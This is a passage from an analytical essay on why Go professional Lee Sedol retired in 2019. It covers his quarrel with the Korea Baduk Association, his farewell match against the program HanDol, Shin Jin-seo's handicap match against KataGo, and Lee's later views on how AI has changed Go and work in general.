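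A serious argument for compulsory membership is that the players who gain most by leaving also pay the most, so a reserve they can opt out of may lose the contributions it depends on. Lee had even talked of starting a rival association. But in 2016 other professionals seemed reluctant to follow him, according to a user in the thread, and AFP's report that he was the first to leave in 50 years also suggests that a mass departure was unlikely.

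The Korea Baduk Association could also have protected the reserve without making anyone join. It ran the tournaments and handled the prizes, so it could have made a deduction from winnings a published condition of entry, and it was already withholding money from Lee's. Instead, it gave a private members' group control over whether a professional could work in Korea, and did so only months before its best-known opponent stopped playing. Lee's objection to the membership rule was stronger than his objection to the subsidy, and the 2019 rule strengthened it further.

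The reports that 여 collected describe the lawsuit in two ways. Hankyoreh wrote that Lee had sued the players' association to recover the 3 to 5 per cent it had deducted over the years, which could have come to hundreds of millions of won. Other reports say he sued the Korea Baduk Association over the roughly 32 million won it had withheld since his resignation. This smaller sum is less than 5 per cent of what he earned in the first half of 2016, so if those reports are right, he was probably fighting more for principle than money. Both sides were expected to continue the case after he retired in November 2019, and it is unclear how it ended.

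## Why he retired, and what he has done and said since

Lee submitted his resignation to the Korea Baduk Association on 19 November 2019, at age 36, after 24 years as a professional. The foreign press reported that he was leaving because nobody could beat AI any more. Some Korean reporters pointed instead to his poor results and his quarrel with the Association. John Power, who covered Japanese Go for the American Go E-Journal, was not surprised. He noted in *The Power Report* (Power, 2019) that Lee had been hinting at retirement and had once taken a long leave. Lee's own explanation has changed over the years.

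### What Lee gave as his reason

Lee first talked of retiring in 2013, before AlphaGo was publicly known. He was having a bad year, and said he planned to retire within three years and move to the United States to promote Go. The three years ended shortly before the AlphaGo match, but he kept playing.

He raised retirement again in March 2019, after losing a special match in Seoul to Ke Jie, then 21. Lee said that year might be his last. According to inform.kz's *Go master Lee Se-dol, the only human to beat AI AlphaGo, retires*, a reporter asked why, and Lee pointed to Ke and said it would only get harder to beat players that young. He added that he felt exhausted, and did not mention AI. His weak results in 2018 supported what he said.

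Eight months later, Lee gave AI as his main reason for retiring. He told the Yonhap news agency that even the world's number one now faced "an entity that cannot be defeated". AFP's *韓国のトップ囲碁棋士、AIを「打ち負かすのは不可能」として引退決断* (2019) carried a fuller version of his remarks, in which he said he had realised that becoming number one would not put him at the top. He also attributed his single win against AlphaGo to a bug in how the program responded to his play.

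On Korean television in June 2020, Lee made the weaker claim that AlphaGo had "influenced" his decision to retire, in remarks that Kim reported. He also said that he had learned Go as a kind of scholarship and art, and that AI had made him wonder whether it was really worth so much. If he could live his life again, he said, he would still learn the game but would not turn professional. In July 2024 he told The New York Times that losing to AlphaGo had felt like the collapse of his whole world, and that he had retired because he no longer enjoyed playing.

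Lee gave his most detailed account of why he retired in an August 2026 interview with 연 (2026), *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*. He said that art has no right answers and should not have any, but that once AI arrived, players were in effect studying from an answer sheet. He had expected to advance the technique of Go, show others a direction and inspire them. A player who has to understand and follow AI can't do that, so the work lost its meaning for him.

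Lee's 2019 statement is about rank, while those of 2020 and 2026 are about discovery. The complaint about discovery fits the dates better. If an unbeatable program had been enough to make Lee retire, he might have left when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May 2017, but he played for two more years. It was only from about 2018 that many players could run programs of that strength at home and check every move of their own games. Lee lost his special role as an inventor of moves when his rivals started learning from those programs.

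Go programs can make mistakes, as AlphaGo did in game four, but a professional preparing for a tournament only needs advice that is better than any human's.

### The players who stayed

Most professionals faced the same programs and kept playing. Korea still has hundreds of them, so AI does not make a Go career impossible or pointless for everyone. Two who stayed are useful comparisons with Lee, because one was his role model and the other succeeded him as Korea's best player.

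Lee Chang-ho, who is 51, became the first professional Go player in the world to win 2,000 games when he beat Choi Myung-hoon in an event called the Legend League. Asked what had kept him going for 40 years, he said only that he liked Go and kept playing it, according to 권 (2026), in *세계 최초 프로 통산 2000승…‘돌부처’ 이창호 “좋아하는 바둑, 그냥 꾸준히 했을 뿐*. He had also stopped being the best player in the world more than ten years before AlphaGo, and had long been used to playing without expecting to be the best again.

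Lee Sedol's memories of Lee Chang-ho complicate his 2019 explanation for retiring, because an opponent who seemed unbeatable had made him work harder when he was young. On a 2020 television show, he called Lee Chang-ho "truly the AlphaGo of that time" and practically a god of Go. In their 2001 final, Lee Sedol won the first two games and lost the next three, then wept over Go for the first time in his life. But he showed two years later that Lee Chang-ho could be beaten, whereas at 36 he had no such hope against a program that was still improving.

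Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, is the better comparison. He was about 16 when Lee played AlphaGo, so programs have been stronger than human players for his whole adult career. In July 2026 he played three games in Seoul against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. He took two handicap stones in each game, an open acknowledgement that KataGo was stronger.

KataGo won the first game on 17 July, when Shin resigned after 245 moves, according to 이 (2026) in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. Two days later Shin won the second by 4.5 points, after 299 moves and almost five hours. He won the third on 21 July by 11.5 points and took the match 2–1, according to 강 (2026) in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*.

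The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours for each game, plus 30 seconds a move in overtime. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the two stones put him about 17 points ahead at the start. He spent the second game protecting that lead. He chose a long standard sequence in the opening because it settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He said afterwards that he had still thought he was losing at one point in the middle game.

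His wins were still impressive. The newspaper Chosun Ilbo, quoted in 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), pointed out that KataGo had previously beaten professionals overwhelmingly even with a two-stone handicap in their favor. But winning with a head start is a different goal from being the best, and it mostly meant avoiding the kind of fighting Lee had been famous for.

There is still a market for human Go at the top, despite AI. In November 2026 Shin became the highest earner in the history of Korean Go, with more than 11 billion won in career prize money, according to 이데일리's *26세 신진서, 바둑 통산 상금 1위 등극...누적 110억5000만원 돌파* (2026). That is over a billion won more than Lee earned in prizes.

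The AI explanation fails as a general claim about professional Go, but it may well be true of Lee. He wanted to lead the game and add to it, while players who enjoy competing, or who grew up treating programs as teachers, had less to lose from AI. His account is hard to test because only he knows what he wanted. In its favour, he has described Go as an art in much the same way since 2020.

### Younger rivals and the quarrel

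The reasons Lee gave in March and November 2019 overlap more than they seem to. The young players he found hard to beat were also the ones studying with AI. In September 2026, he said that a player who understands even three out of ten moves suggested by a program can rank among the best. If that was already partly true in 2019, some of the decline he put down to age came from a change in how players trained. That change can't explain all of his decline, which began before AlphaGo.

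Lee's age and results best explain when he retired. Both times he announced plans to stop playing, in 2013 and in March 2019, he was winning no more than about 60 per cent of his games.

The dispute with the authorities probably explains why he resigned outright. A player in decline can play only a few events a year and remain a professional into old age. But from July 2019, Lee could do this in Korea only by rejoining the players' association, which he had left and, by one account, was suing. In one of the articles that 여 collected, the writer inferred that the quarrel, alongside poor results, was a likely main reason for his retirement. The agency reports that week quoted Lee only on AI.

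The same article includes an argument against the quarrel being his only reason for retiring. Some people doubted that Lee had really retired, because resigning in Korea did not bar him from tournaments in China or Japan. He had considered moving to Japan in 2009 and had earned well in China for years. He did not continue his career abroad, though he could have if the Korean authorities had been his only problem.

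### The farewell match against HanDol

Lee ended his career in December 2019 with three games against HanDol, a Go program. The Korean company NHN had developed HanDol using game records from the online Go service it had run since 1999. In January 2019 HanDol beat five of Korea's leading professionals in a row, and in August it came third in an international tournament for Go programs.

Each result in the match changed the handicap for the next game. Modern professionals almost never play each other this way, because it shows how much stronger one player is than the other. According to the reports 여 collected, no professional had played such a match against an AI before, and people in Korean Go put the gap between the best programs and professionals at two or three stones.

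Lee received a two-stone handicap in the first game. If he won, he would play the second game without a handicap, and if he lost, he would receive three stones. If the score was 1–1, he would receive two stones again in the last game. After two losses he would receive four, and after two wins he would have to give HanDol a handicap.

| Game | Date (December 2019) | Lee's handicap | Komi Lee gave | Winner |
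|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | Two stones | 7.5 points | Lee |
| 2 | 19 | None | 7.5 points | HanDol |
| 3 | 21 | Two stones | 7.5 points | HanDol |

A player who takes handicap stones does not normally give komi as well, but Lee had to, because HanDol had learned the game with Black always giving 7.5 points and NHN could not change the setting. This made his handicap smaller than it looked. Komi of about seven points makes up for half a move, so a full extra move is worth about 14. Two stones put Black a move and a half ahead, or about 21 points, and komi cut Lee's advantage to between 13 and 14. Shin started his games against KataGo with a larger advantage.

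Yang Gun, the former head of the players' association, had predicted that Lee would not win easily even with two stones. Lee won the first game, so the second was an even game with komi, which he lost. He lost the third, again with two stones, after 181 moves in Sinan, his home county. One win and one loss at two stones fit the estimate of two or three stones, though two games are too few to confirm it.

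HanCinema's *Go Champion Lee Se-dol Loses 2:1 Against Korean AI* reports that Lee fought back tears as he told the press he had enjoyed the match. His mother, who had come by ferry and bus, surprised him with flowers. He earned 200 million won for the three games, about as much as his fees from the AlphaGo match. He had no plans yet.

### Work since 2019

Lee has since written books, given lectures, designed board games and appeared on television, including *The Devil's Plan*, a Netflix series in which contestants eliminate each other in strategy games. He told 연 that he had expected none of this when he retired, and that he tries many things hoping to get better at them. He is still looking for what he calls his "main" occupation.

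His most formal position is at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST), where he had lectured in 2023. UNIST (2025) announced his appointment as a collaborating professor in mechanical engineering and at its graduate school of AI, from 17 February 2025 to February 2028. With Kang Soo Lee, a mechanical engineer, he took on a year-long course in which students design and develop their own board games. The university also planned for him to give a leadership lecture to 500 undergraduates.

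In October 2026 the Korean broadcaster KBS presented *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, a five-part reality series in which he tries jobs that AI can't yet do, such as washing the windows of tall buildings and delivering yogurt drinks. The producer timed it for the tenth anniversary of the AlphaGo match, according to Lee Yoon-seo. The title is a joke, since he has more than a year left in his professorship.

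It plays on a line Lee uses himself. In August 2026 he told 연, laughing, that he was in a way the first person to lose a job to AI. He means that the job stopped being the one he had trained for. The line isn't literally true, since nobody dismissed him, tournaments still paid well, and software had replaced workers in other trades long before 2019.

### What he says about AI in Go

Lee speaks with most authority about how AI has changed professional Go. In a July 2026 lecture, summarised in 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026), he said that AI had widened the gap between the top players and the rest. Everyone can now learn from the same strong programs, but Lee said the best players gain more because they understand more of what the programs show them.

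*알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reports that he returned to the point at a public discussion in Seoul on 9 September. He said that the difference between himself and Shin was like that between heaven and earth, and that he would now need handicap stones to play Shin. He attributed this to AI's enormous progress. Players once rested or looked through game records the day before a match, but now they practise with programs until just before it starts.

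His explanation is plausible, but the comparison with Shin is poor evidence for it. Lee is 43 and has not competed for seven years, so he would be far behind Shin even without AlphaGo. A single player could dominate Go before AI too, as Lee Chang-ho did in the 1990s. A better test would compare the rating gaps between the top players and the middle of the profession before and after 2016.

Lee also said something in September that conflicts with his reasons for retiring. He said that after years of studying AI, players understand it much better and have begun to play a human kind of Go again, using its patterns as a basis for original games. If he is right, the creative work he thought AI had ended has partly come back for players who were willing to spend years learning from AI first, and Lee retired just as those years were beginning.

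His view of the 2016 match has softened too. Straight after it, he said he never wanted to play such a match again. In August 2026, he said that if he could go back, he would of course accept, and called it a great honour to have been the first. He regrets that he knew too little about AI and prepared badly, and thinks better preparation might have changed a lot. It might have won him another game, since he led in the fifth, but probably not the match, given that Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo a year later, although Ke faced a stronger version.

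### What he says about everyone else

Lee treats Go as an early case of what is now happening in other fields, and estimates that AI reached Go about five years before it reached them. He told 연 that he had always expected AI to affect people's lives enormously but had not foreseen the form it would take, and that it had advanced faster than he expected once large language models arrived. He thinks the current stage, in which AI systems carry out tasks on their own, will last a few years at most.

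Lee's advice is mostly for young people. He tells them to build their own knowledge and ability first, because tools are useful only to people who have both, and to think about what kind of work they want to do before worrying about getting hired. He also tells them not to face the future with vague dread.

Lee's advice to learn first follows from his experience. A Go program shows weak and strong players the same move, but only the strong players can work out why it is good. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because every game has a winner and a program can grade each move within seconds, so students quickly find out what they have misunderstood. Few jobs provide such quick and clear feedback. Lee said in July that AI is overwhelming within limited domains, while people set the direction and the philosophy. His advice about work in general goes well beyond the one limited domain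 he knows extremely well.

He sounds much more cheerful in 2026 than he did in 2019, when he talked about AI mainly as something he could not beat, or in 2024, when he dwelt on what it had taken from him. He now jokes about his unemployment and recommends working with AI. Part of the change may come from where he works and speaks. He teaches at a university with a graduate school of AI, and the September discussion was part of a conference that a newspaper held with the science ministry to promote the technology. His account of his own loss has changed less. In the August interview, he told others not to be afraid but still said that AI had taken the meaning out of his profession.
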